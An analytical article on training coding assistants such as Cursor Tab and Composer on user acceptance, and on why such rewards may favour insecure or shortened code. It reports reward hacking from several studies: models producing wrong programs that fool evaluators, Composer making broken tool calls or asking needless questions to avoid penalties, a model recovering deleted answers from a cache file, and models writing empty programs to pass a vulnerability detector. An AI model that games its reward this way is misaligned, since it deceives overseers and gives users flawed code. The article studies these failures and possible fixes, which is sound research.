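
Three rejections cancel one acceptance, which is where the 25% threshold comes from.

A real model writes a suggestion in small pieces of text called tokens. Pressing Tab doesn't show which part of the code the developer liked, and the basic method applies the reward to every token in the suggestion. If a developer accepts the web shop's order function because it finds the right order, the update also makes the model more likely to write the code that joins the visitor's text into the SQL command.

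The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor needs fresh responses after every update. Deploying a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor receives about 25 to 33 million requests per step, though the model shows no suggestion for some of them.

A simpler way to raise the acceptance rate is to filter suggestions. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor's team guesses that the score predicted acceptance. A filter affects only whether a suggestion appears, while Cursor's training can also change the code the model writes.

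### Fewer suggestions, the same number accepted

Cursor reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two gives 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, so developers accepted about as many suggestions as before. Suppose the old model's acceptance rate was 30%, a number invented for this example:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
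| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |
| Total reward | 50 | About 106 |

The total reward doubles, almost entirely because the model makes fewer suggestions that developers reject. This helps developers concentrate, but it doesn't show that the accepted code got better. Cursor's post reports nothing about later edits, faults or security.

Updates to Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict a developer's next change, followed a similar pattern in 2025. The last column is calculated from the other two.

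| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

GitHub trained these models using a reward from a large reasoning model, which graded each suggestion for correctness and for how easy the change was to read. Acceptance was not part of the reward, but GitHub used it, among other measures, to decide which version to release. Over the summer it tested nearly thirty candidates, none of which was good enough to replace the May version. Choosing the version with the highest acceptance rate also favours whatever developers accept, but much more weakly than training on acceptance would, because there are only a few dozen versions to choose from.

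The acceptance rate can rise while developers accept less code. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 535 Copilot users at Microsoft to test a filter that hides suggestions developers would probably reject. In one setting, the filter hid 52.9% of suggestions, and developers had rejected 91.3% of those. These figures imply that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to about 38%, but developers would have lost about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. The paper puts the new rate at 45.6% and calls this a likely overestimate. Its formula subtracts too few of the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden.

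### An open version with a ten-second rule

Jackson and colleagues don't explain when a suggestion that gets no response counts as rejected. The developers of RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning, specify this in their imitation of the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how they modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report each response. Pressing Tab counts as acceptance. Making another edit or letting ten seconds pass without pressing Tab counts as rejection.

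Ten seconds is enough for a developer to recognise a line they were about to type, but it may not be enough to check whether a database query is safe. If a developer studies the order function for twelve seconds, this rule counts it as rejected. Code that needs careful reading could therefore receive less reward than code that looks right at a glance, even if developers would eventually accept both.

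Some developers accept code first and check it later, a habit that *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) also notes. The model therefore receives its reward before they check the code, and the reward stays the same if they then find a flaw and delete the code.

RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent* explains how to run the system with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model. The system uses PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much one batch of responses can change the model. RLinf's developers couldn't use GRPO, a common alternative, because it compares several answers to the same request and a programmer normally responds to only one. They also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and chose a small step size to keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned.

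RLinf's published result is weak evidence of real acceptance. The team had too few users to test on, so another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored completions from 0 to 10 instead. After training on 3,000 Python samples, the small model's average score on 1,000 others rose from 4.532 to 6.897, above the 6.545 of a model in the same family with about twenty times as many parameters. In RLinf's instructions, a language model also simulates developers' feedback during training, so part of the gain may come from learning to write completions that a language model scores highly.

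### When the reward favours insecure code

Suppose an assistant can complete the order function with either the insecure query, built by joining strings, or the secure parameterised one. Say developers accept the insecure version 40% of the time and the secure version 34% of the time. These rates are invented, but such a gap could arise if the file's other queries are also built by joining strings, so the insecure version looks more familiar.

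With Cursor's example reward, the average reward is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 for the insecure version and 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 for the secure one. Both are above zero, so showing either version is better than showing nothing. But the insecure version's reward is 0.06 higher, so training makes that version more common.

The one-weight model can show how this would develop if the weight now sets the chance of writing the insecure version. That chance starts at 50%, and the step size is the same as before. If chance variation averages out, the insecure share reaches 75% after about 800 suggestions and 90% after about 2,200.

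| Insecure share of suggestions | Overall acceptance rate | Insecure share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.0% | 54% |
| 75% | 38.5% | 78% |
| 90% | 39.4% | 91% |

The company would see its acceptance rate rise from 37.0% to 39.4% and could reasonably take this for an improvement. The invented step size affects how fast the change happens, but its direction depends only on which version developers accept more often, because the reward subtracts the same 0.25 from both.

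| Insecure version accepted | Secure version accepted | Expected rewards | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34% | 0.15 and 0.09 | More insecure code |
| 37% | 37% | 0.12 and 0.12 | No systematic change |
| 30% | 37% | 0.05 and 0.12 | Less insecure code |

If acceptance is unrelated to security, the reward favours neither the secure version nor the flawed one. If developers recognise the flaw and reject the code, training makes the model less likely to produce that flaw for all users, including those who would have missed it.

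The threshold can stop the model from showing a secure version at all. If developers accepted that version only 24% of the time, its expected reward would be −0.01, which is worse than showing nothing, while the insecure version's would still be 0.15.

Which of these cases applies may depend on the weakness. Many programmers would recognise a query built by joining strings, but a missing ownership check leaves no code on the screen for them to notice. Training on acceptance could therefore reduce the flaws developers recognise while leaving the others as common as before, or make those others more common if developers are less likely to accept code that includes the extra check. The user studies don't settle this.

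The reward could still do harm even if habit and setting largely predict acceptance, as Jiang and colleagues found. Mozannar and colleagues found that what a developer was doing at the time also mattered. With 21 programmers, adding each person's own account of their activity, such as thinking or reading documentation, raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. If these influences affect secure and insecure suggestions equally, they add only noise, which averages out over a large amount of data. By a rough calculation, about 1,000 showings of each version are enough to tell a 40% acceptance rate from 34% reliably, and about 37,000 of each would reveal a gap of one percentage point. With tens of millions of requests per training step, Cursor's method could respond to differences that no individual developer would notice.

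Training can also change the overall share of insecure code by changing when the model makes suggestions. If developers are wary of suggestions in password or payment code and accept fewer than a quarter of them, the model learns to show nothing there. Developers would then write that code themselves or ask an agent for it. They would accept fewer insecure completions even if the model hadn't learned to write safer ones.

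### Why short suggestions earn more

Acceptance has a known bias towards short suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues warned that splitting a suggestion into shorter ones increases the number of acceptances. The first line of a function is also more likely to match what the developer wants than the whole function is.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this by training a model on the Copilot records to predict acceptance from a suggestion and the code before it. They then cut off the correct solutions to 164 short Python problems at every possible point. For the solution `return np.mean(x)`, the candidates would include `return` alone and the whole line. They used the model to choose the candidate with the highest predicted chance of acceptance.

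When the prompt contained only the problem description, the lengths of the top-ranked candidates were spread almost evenly from very short to complete. When it also contained at least the first line of the solution, the predictor ranked a candidate from the first fifth of the solution highest in over 60 of the 164 problems. In at least 40, the top-ranked candidate was a single token. Every full solution was correct, so the predictor often ranked a fragment above working code.

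The experiment ranked existing text and didn't retrain a model. The predictor had also learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown, which may already have been short. Still, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with the original Copilot and later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Cursor's real reward takes size into account, which may reduce the bias towards short suggestions.

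A bias towards shorter suggestions could affect security where safe code is longer. A parameterised database query is about as long as one built by joining strings, so the bias favours neither. But checking that an order belongs to the customer requesting it takes extra lines, as does checking a file's real location before opening it. Each extra line gives the developer another reason to reject the suggestion. No study has tested this link directly, and a model that offers code line by line could still suggest the check as a separate step.

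### Programs that pass the evaluator's tests

The closest experiment to training on acceptance measured correctness rather than security. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win people's approval, then tested whether people had become worse at judging the results. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model based on people's judgements or a cheaper substitute for them.

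In the programming half of the study, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. A program was correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train on, so they based the reward on how evaluators worked. The evaluators they watched wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 to the rest.

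This substitute resembled human judgement fairly closely. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run their own tests, and earned more money for correct verdicts.

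| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The evaluators checked the later programs at least as carefully as the earlier ones, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

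The incorrect programs had become harder to catch. Before training, they typically failed an evaluator's first test. Afterwards, some passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The later programs also had fewer helper functions, more tangled logic, and fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

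Rewarding a program for passing two tests is much like accepting a suggestion after trying it on ordinary input. The insecure order function would pass two tests with genuine order numbers and earn the full reward. In a second training run, the researchers rewarded only programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators' mistaken approvals rose much less, which supports the idea that the weak reward caused the first run's poor results.

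The size of the effect doesn't carry over to a tool like Tab. During training, tests took the place of people accepting code, and nobody measured security. Tab's users spend seconds on a suggestion instead of ten minutes, which should make mistakes more likely. But they usually know what they were about to write, and a line or two is easier to check than a whole program. The statistical evidence is also thin. Nine of the ten evaluators did worse on the later programs, but the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

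Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. Most concern the other half of the study, where a model answered questions about long stories. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text, and the model that assigned the reward was not given the story. When they repaired one version of this task and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking (a rise in reward that its designers didn't intend) disappeared.

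The programming task had a milder form of the same fault. The software cut short about 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this token limit may have led the model to write dense code that is hard to read. They didn't repeat the programming training or the human evaluation, so their criticism weakens this result but doesn't overturn it. The run that rewarded passing every test probably had the same limits. If so, the limits alone can't explain why training with the two-test reward misled evaluators so much more.

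Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. They write that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, which includes acceptance. They are more doubtful about feedback from paid annotators, which Wen and colleagues set out to imitate.

### How to measure the effect on security

A direct measurement would test the same model for vulnerabilities before and after training on acceptance. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) reports the closest published figure. Ordinary PPO without a security objective lowered a combined score for function and security by 2.0% compared with the baseline. The decline is small and the training didn't use developers' acceptances, but the result shows that reinforcement learning can raise its own reward without making code safer.

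CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises a similar concern about benchmarks in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*. Many benchmarks test only whether code works, which may encourage companies to put function ahead of security when they train models.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) trains a model with security checks on 655 tasks, then evaluates it on 164 others using function and safety tests that are not part of the reward. A similar test could compare two versions of a completion model by having both complete the same unfinished programs, such as those Pearce and colleagues wrote for Copilot, and counting the vulnerable results.

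Such a test would have to record how often each version offers no completion, because a model that has learned to withhold completions in risky places may produce fewer vulnerable ones without writing safer code. It would also need a third version, trained for just as long on a different reward, to separate the effect of rewarding acceptance from the effect of further training.

To detect a rise in the share of vulnerable completions from, say, 40% to 42%, the test would need roughly 9,500 completions from each version, and more if many of them came from the same few prompts. Cursor handles 400 million requests a day, so it could easily generate that many, and it could compare two versions of Tab this way without showing users any of the vulnerable suggestions.

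## Rewards from retained edits and security checks

A company that trains a model on which suggestions developers accept can wait to see whether they keep the code, check the code for flaws directly, or remove bad examples before training. Waiting helps only with flaws that developers notice. Direct checks have made small models' code much safer in experiments, although a model can learn to pass a weak check without writing safer code. Filtering is the simplest correction, but it depends on how accurately the checker identifies bad examples.

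### A new version of the agent every five hours

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on how users respond to its work. Agents normally learn in simulated projects. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that these can imitate a computer accurately but not the person giving the instructions, a problem that training on real sessions avoids. Each cycle works much like Tab's training and uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. Before deploying a new version, Cursor tests it to make sure it hasn't become much worse.

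A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Even so, the rewards are noisy, and progress requires large batches.

The tests run before deployment could catch some declines that users miss. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark built from its engineers' own sessions, plus separate tests of code quality, unwanted edits, ambiguous requests, following instructions and handling interruptions. None of these is specifically about security.

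Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, the number of users or how long an edit had to stay to count as retained. The share of retained edits can also rise because the agent attempts fewer risky ones, much as Tab's acceptance rate rose when it made fewer suggestions.

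### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer also learned ways to raise its reward without doing better work. An agent reads files and runs commands by calling tools, and Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer therefore learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 earned by making a broken call and having the example discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

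In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made asking a worse choice than editing, so Composer would have kept making fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

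Both hacks worked because doing nothing useful earned a reward of zero, which is better than a likely penalty. Cursor's example reward for Tab deliberately uses the same rule so that the model makes no suggestion when the developer probably won't accept it. That is harmless in a completion tool but not in an agent, whose user is waiting for something they asked for.

### What users can expose

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to fix the training.

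This argument works well for failures that users can see. Someone who asks for a refund function and gets a third clarifying question knows something is wrong. Even so, Cursor says it caught the clarifying questions by monitoring the rate of edits, not by reading complaints.

The argument doesn't work for the web shop's insecure order function. The function finds the right order, so the user keeps the edit and sends no dissatisfied follow-up. If training made such functions more common, both measures would still look good, and users would have no bug to report.

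Jackson and colleagues limit their claim to a reward that "truly captures what users want". Users presumably want secure code, but their responses can reflect only the flaws they notice. In the user studies, many participants believed their insecure code was secure.

### Why retention is a weak reward

Retention improves on acceptance in one way, because developers have time to run, review and delete the code before it is measured. GitHub uses retention as a product measure and reports that a newer completion model delivers 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Counting characters also removes the advantage of splitting a suggestion in half, since the two halves together contain no more characters than the whole.

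Retention is a poor reward for distinguishing good code from bad. Rahman and colleagues found that about nine in ten lines are still unchanged two weeks after the merge, whether an agent or a person wrote them, so nearly all code would receive the same reward.

Take the two versions of the order function from the acceptance example, where developers accept the insecure version 40% of the time and the secure one 34% of the time. Suppose a suggestion now earns 0.75 only if the developer accepts it and it stays unchanged for two weeks, and otherwise earns −0.25. If 90% of accepted code stays unchanged in both cases, the average rewards are:

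- Insecure: 0.40 × 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.110
- Secure: 0.34 × 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.056

Training still favours the insecure version. To reverse this, developers would have to spot the flaw often enough to change more than 23.5% of the accepted insecure versions within two weeks, compared with 10% of the secure ones.

A reward for retained code also rewards flaws that nobody notices. Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they traced to AI commits were still in the projects' latest versions. A retention reward would have treated the unchanged lines behind those issues as good code.

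Rewarding retention also penalizes good code that someone edits because requirements have changed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* reports that, in the earlier survival study, 35.6% of commits modifying agent code were corrective, compared with 32.5% for human code. If about 10% of lines change within two weeks and a third of those changes are corrections, about 3% of lines lose their reward because of a fault, and twice as many lose it for other reasons. This is a rough estimate, because the shares count commits rather than lines and cover a longer period.

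A company could penalise only corrective changes, but it would have to classify the reason for each change, and the same study found that keyword rules and language models often classify the same change differently. A model could also get more of its code retained, without improving the code, by putting new code in files that people rarely edit.

The two-week delay is also a problem because it spans about 67 of Cursor's five-hour cycles, so the reward would apply to a version of the model that Cursor had replaced long ago. Jackson and colleagues say that training on data from older versions is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is fast enough for training but leaves little time for anyone to find a security flaw.

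Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished results instead of single edits. But a single reward for a long task doesn't identify which step went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one remedy. The training software inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint. Cursor has used this for tool errors, coding style and communication. The method could also target a vulnerable line of code, but only if something else had already found it.

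### How large a security penalty has to be

A reward can depend directly on security if software checks the code and subtracts a penalty for each flaw it finds. The penalty has to outweigh developers' preference for the insecure code.

With acceptance alone, the two versions of the order function earned 0.15 and 0.09. Now treat them as two styles of database query that the model uses in many places. Suppose that queries built by joining strings are insecure 50% of the time, because in the other half the program itself supplies the text. Suppose that parameterised queries are insecure 10% of the time, for example because an ownership check is missing. These rates are invented. If w is the weight of the penalty and the checker makes no mistakes, the average rewards are:

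- Joined strings: 0.15 − 0.50w
- Parameterised: 0.09 − 0.10w

The parameterised style earns more when 0.40w exceeds 0.06, so the weight w must be above 0.15. If the checker finds only half the flaws, both penalties halve and w must be above 0.30.

False alarms raise the weight further because they also penalise secure code. If the checker catches a share c of the flaws and wrongly flags a share f of the secure code, the condition becomes:

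w > 0.06 / (0.40 × (c − f))

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* measured these error rates on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security-related tasks, for several checkers, including the paper's own method, FALCON. FALCON runs attacks against the program and applies fixed rules to the results. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to the invented example. At the weight shown, both styles earn the same reward.

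| Checker | Flaws caught | Secure code flagged | Weight needed | Reward for either style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Finds half the flaws | 50% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| FALCON's fixed rules | 97.4% | 2.3% | 0.16 | 0.071 |
| GPT-5.2 reading the code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 0.70 | −0.277 |
| CodeQL | 33.6% | 18.0% | 0.96 | −0.097 |

With CodeQL or GPT-5.2 as the checker, a penalty large enough to reverse the model's preference for joined strings also makes the reward for both styles negative. The model would get a higher reward by showing nothing, so it would learn to stop suggesting database queries instead of writing safer ones. With a smaller penalty, it would keep preferring joined strings.

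FALCON's figures are optimistic because the test supplied attack inputs whose correct verdict was already known. In practice, FALCON also has to find an attack that works.

Average rates can also hide a type of flaw that a checker never detects. Static analysers often miss absent checks, as *SPLASH* (2026) also notes. If an analyser never detects missing ownership checks, giving its results more weight in the reward will not make the model add them.

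### Training with tests and a vulnerability detector

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small open models with a reward called REAL. It combines the share of functional tests that a program passes with a static analysis score, which is 1 if the analyser finds no flaw and 0 if it finds any. Code that doesn't run earns −1.

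The analyser follows data through the program. If a visitor's text can reach a database command without a safeguard such as a parameterised query, it reports SQL injection. The researchers also trained models on each part of the reward alone. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on 85 database tasks that it hadn't trained on:

| Reward | Works | No flaw detected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
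| None (before training) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Functional tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and detector | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Rewarding the model only for working code made it much better at writing queries that work, but it almost stopped writing safe ones. The detector passed 75 of the 85 programs before this training and 5 afterwards. Safe and unsafe queries both pass the tests if they return the right rows, so queries built by joining strings may have been easier for the model to get right.

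This is stronger evidence than the 2% fall in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* that rewarding working code can make it less secure. A developer who accepts whatever runs gives a model much the same reward as these tests. But the size of the effect depends on the task. On a broader set of security tasks, the share of safe programs fell only from 39.0% to 34.8%. The share that both worked and were safe rose from 11.0% to 28.7%, because many more programs worked.

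Rewarding only security fails in another way. In early experiments with the detector alone, the model learned to write empty programs or comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. Adding functional tests prevents this, but someone has to write them for every training task. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) notes that if a program must pass every test to earn anything, few attempts earn a reward and the model has little to learn from. That paper and REAL therefore give credit for partial success.

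Yao and colleagues used the same approach for maintainability, with the type checker MyPy in place of the vulnerability detector. The share of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that worked and passed MyPy rose from 10.8% to 62.0%. MyPy checks for problems such as missing type annotations and mismatched types, but it wouldn't flag a database location written inside twenty-one functions.

The same detector supplied the reward and graded the final code, which is an important weakness in the published results. A score of 100% shows that the model learned to satisfy the detector. The paper reports that training on the detector works better than training on security tests, but the detector graded that comparison too.

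### When the checker's score rises but security falls

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* tested trained models with separate function and security tests. In every run, functional tests made up half the reward and a security check the other half. The table shows the share of programs that worked and were secure, for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters:

| Security check in the reward | 3B model | 7B model |
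|---|---|---|
| REAL's static analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM, a model trained to score security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analysis and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and static analysis | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Training reward rose steadily for all the models. With static analysis or SecCodePRM alone, however, the 3-billion-parameter model's results on the separate tests eventually fell, so a company tracking only the reward would have missed the decline.

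Adding FALCON to either of the two weaker checks helped, but combining those two didn't, perhaps because they miss some of the same flaws. FALCON has a language model write scripts that attack the new code, then runs them and records what happens. For example, a script might send `x' OR '1'='1` to the order function. The checker then only has to decide whether that run broke a security rule, which is easier than working out everything the code could do.

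The attack scripts also need checking, because a faulty script can replace the function it is supposed to test, or perform the dangerous operation itself and wrongly attribute it to the function. In tests with coding agents, FALCON rejected 11.4% of its scripts for such reasons.

In a related experiment without any training, GPT-5.4 mini revised its programs over five rounds in response to a checker. When the checker was a language model that only read the code, the share of programs it approved rose by 16.0 percentage points, but the share that were both working and secure didn't rise. With FALCON as the checker, approvals rose by 33.3 points and the share that were both working and secure rose by 25.2. The gains were smaller when agents worked on whole projects. On SusVibes tasks, FALCON raised GPT-5.4's share of secure solutions from 20.3% to 25.3%.

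Most of the work in using FALCON is running the code and maintaining its 21 hand-written rules. During training, it counts code as secure when it finds no evidence either way, so code with flaws that its attacks miss earns the full reward. A model that trains against the same prepared attacks for a long time may learn to resist only those.

Models can game functional tests as well. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly by deleting features from projects and having the model rebuild them, with the projects' tests as the reward. In one case, according to Cursor, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out a deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an outside library. Cursor found these cases with AI monitoring tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing commits made after the change that the model has to reproduce,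 along with files that could expose the answer, and testing each solution in a separate environment. A second model then inspects solutions that pass, and any it classifies as a hack receive no reward. This adds a model call for each passing solution, and the inspecting model can make mistakes.

### What security training costs in function

Training for security can make models worse at writing code that works. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, SecCoderX, with two earlier methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. In the last column, secure code earns credit only to the extent that it works.

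| Method | Secure | Function score | Secure and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security training | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

By this measure, both earlier methods left the model worse than before. But *DeepGuard* (2026) reports that its method largely preserved function while raising the share of code that was both secure and working to 80.8% on a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 70.5% for an older method.

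SecCoderX uses a trained model to judge security because Wu and colleagues found static analysers incomplete and too slow to check thousands of programs per training step. Many analysers also need code that compiles, and a single function may not compile on its own. On four test sets, the trained judge caught 81% of vulnerable code on average, but about 41% of the code it flagged was safe.

Writing tests for 24,000 training tasks would have been expensive, so the researchers used a proxy for whether the code worked. The reward favours code similar in length and structure to what the model wrote before training. Code less than half or more than one and a half times the original length receives a penalty, which stops the model from earning a reward for an empty program.

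The length rule can also penalize a good repair. The web shop's order function has four lines. If a secure version needs three more to check who owns the order, it is 75% longer and earns at most −3 under the published formula, while the insecure original earns 2. The problem mainly affects short functions, because an extra check lengthens a longer function by a smaller percentage.

### Filtering accepted code before training

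A company can also keep acceptance as its basic signal but clean the accepted code before training on it. Suppose it has 1,000 accepted examples, 400 of them insecure. The first three rows use invented numbers, and the last uses CodeQL's error rates from the CWEval test.

| Treatment | Insecure examples | Secure examples | Insecure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Remove half the insecure examples | 200 | 600 | 25% |
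| Count that half at half weight | 300 (weighted) | 600 | 33% |
| Remove everything CodeQL flags | 266 | 492 | 35% |

With CodeQL's error rates, the company would lose almost a quarter of its data and lower the insecure share by only five percentage points. Giving flagged examples less weight, as in the third row, has a smaller effect but keeps some of the value of code the filter flags by mistake.

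Published experiments have filtered general training code, not code that users accepted. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) trained one model on a public dataset and another on the same data without the functions that static analysis flagged. Filtering made the output slightly more secure and had no significant effect on correctness. Both models wrote mostly incorrect code, so the result is weak evidence about a capable assistant. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) ran a larger experiment of the same kind, using over 4.4 million functions. When its model was trained on unfiltered data, 5.85% of the 551,000 functions it generated had at least one quality issue. The paper concludes that clean training data matters.

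Filtering can save money because less data takes less time to train on. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) cites a filter called CleanTest that cut training time by 25% on one Java dataset and 10% on another. But the wrong filter can make a model worse. GitHub stars, like acceptance, reflect what people liked, and according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the developers of OpenCoder found that keeping only code from projects with many stars reduced the variety of the data and harmed the model.

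Removing an insecure example doesn't teach the model to avoid that kind of code. The model can still write it, much as Composer could still make invalid tool calls when training discarded them. Filtering also can't add secure code that developers rejected. If they always rejected the version with the ownership check, the accepted data contains no examples of it.

One alternative is to repair the insecure example and train the model to prefer the repaired version to the original. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes one such method, LPO, which used feedback from the static analysers CodeQL and Bandit to refine its pairs. Two small models trained this way produced 31% and 64% fewer insecure files.

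Such training may not need much data. *SecPI* (2026) trained reasoning models on about 1,300 worked examples of security reasoning and reports better results than PurpCode, which used reinforcement learning on 78,000 samples. This training preserved function, whereas adding security instructions to the prompt lowered o3's score on ordinary programming problems by 6.2%. For accepted code, the company would still need to find the insecure examples before repairing them.
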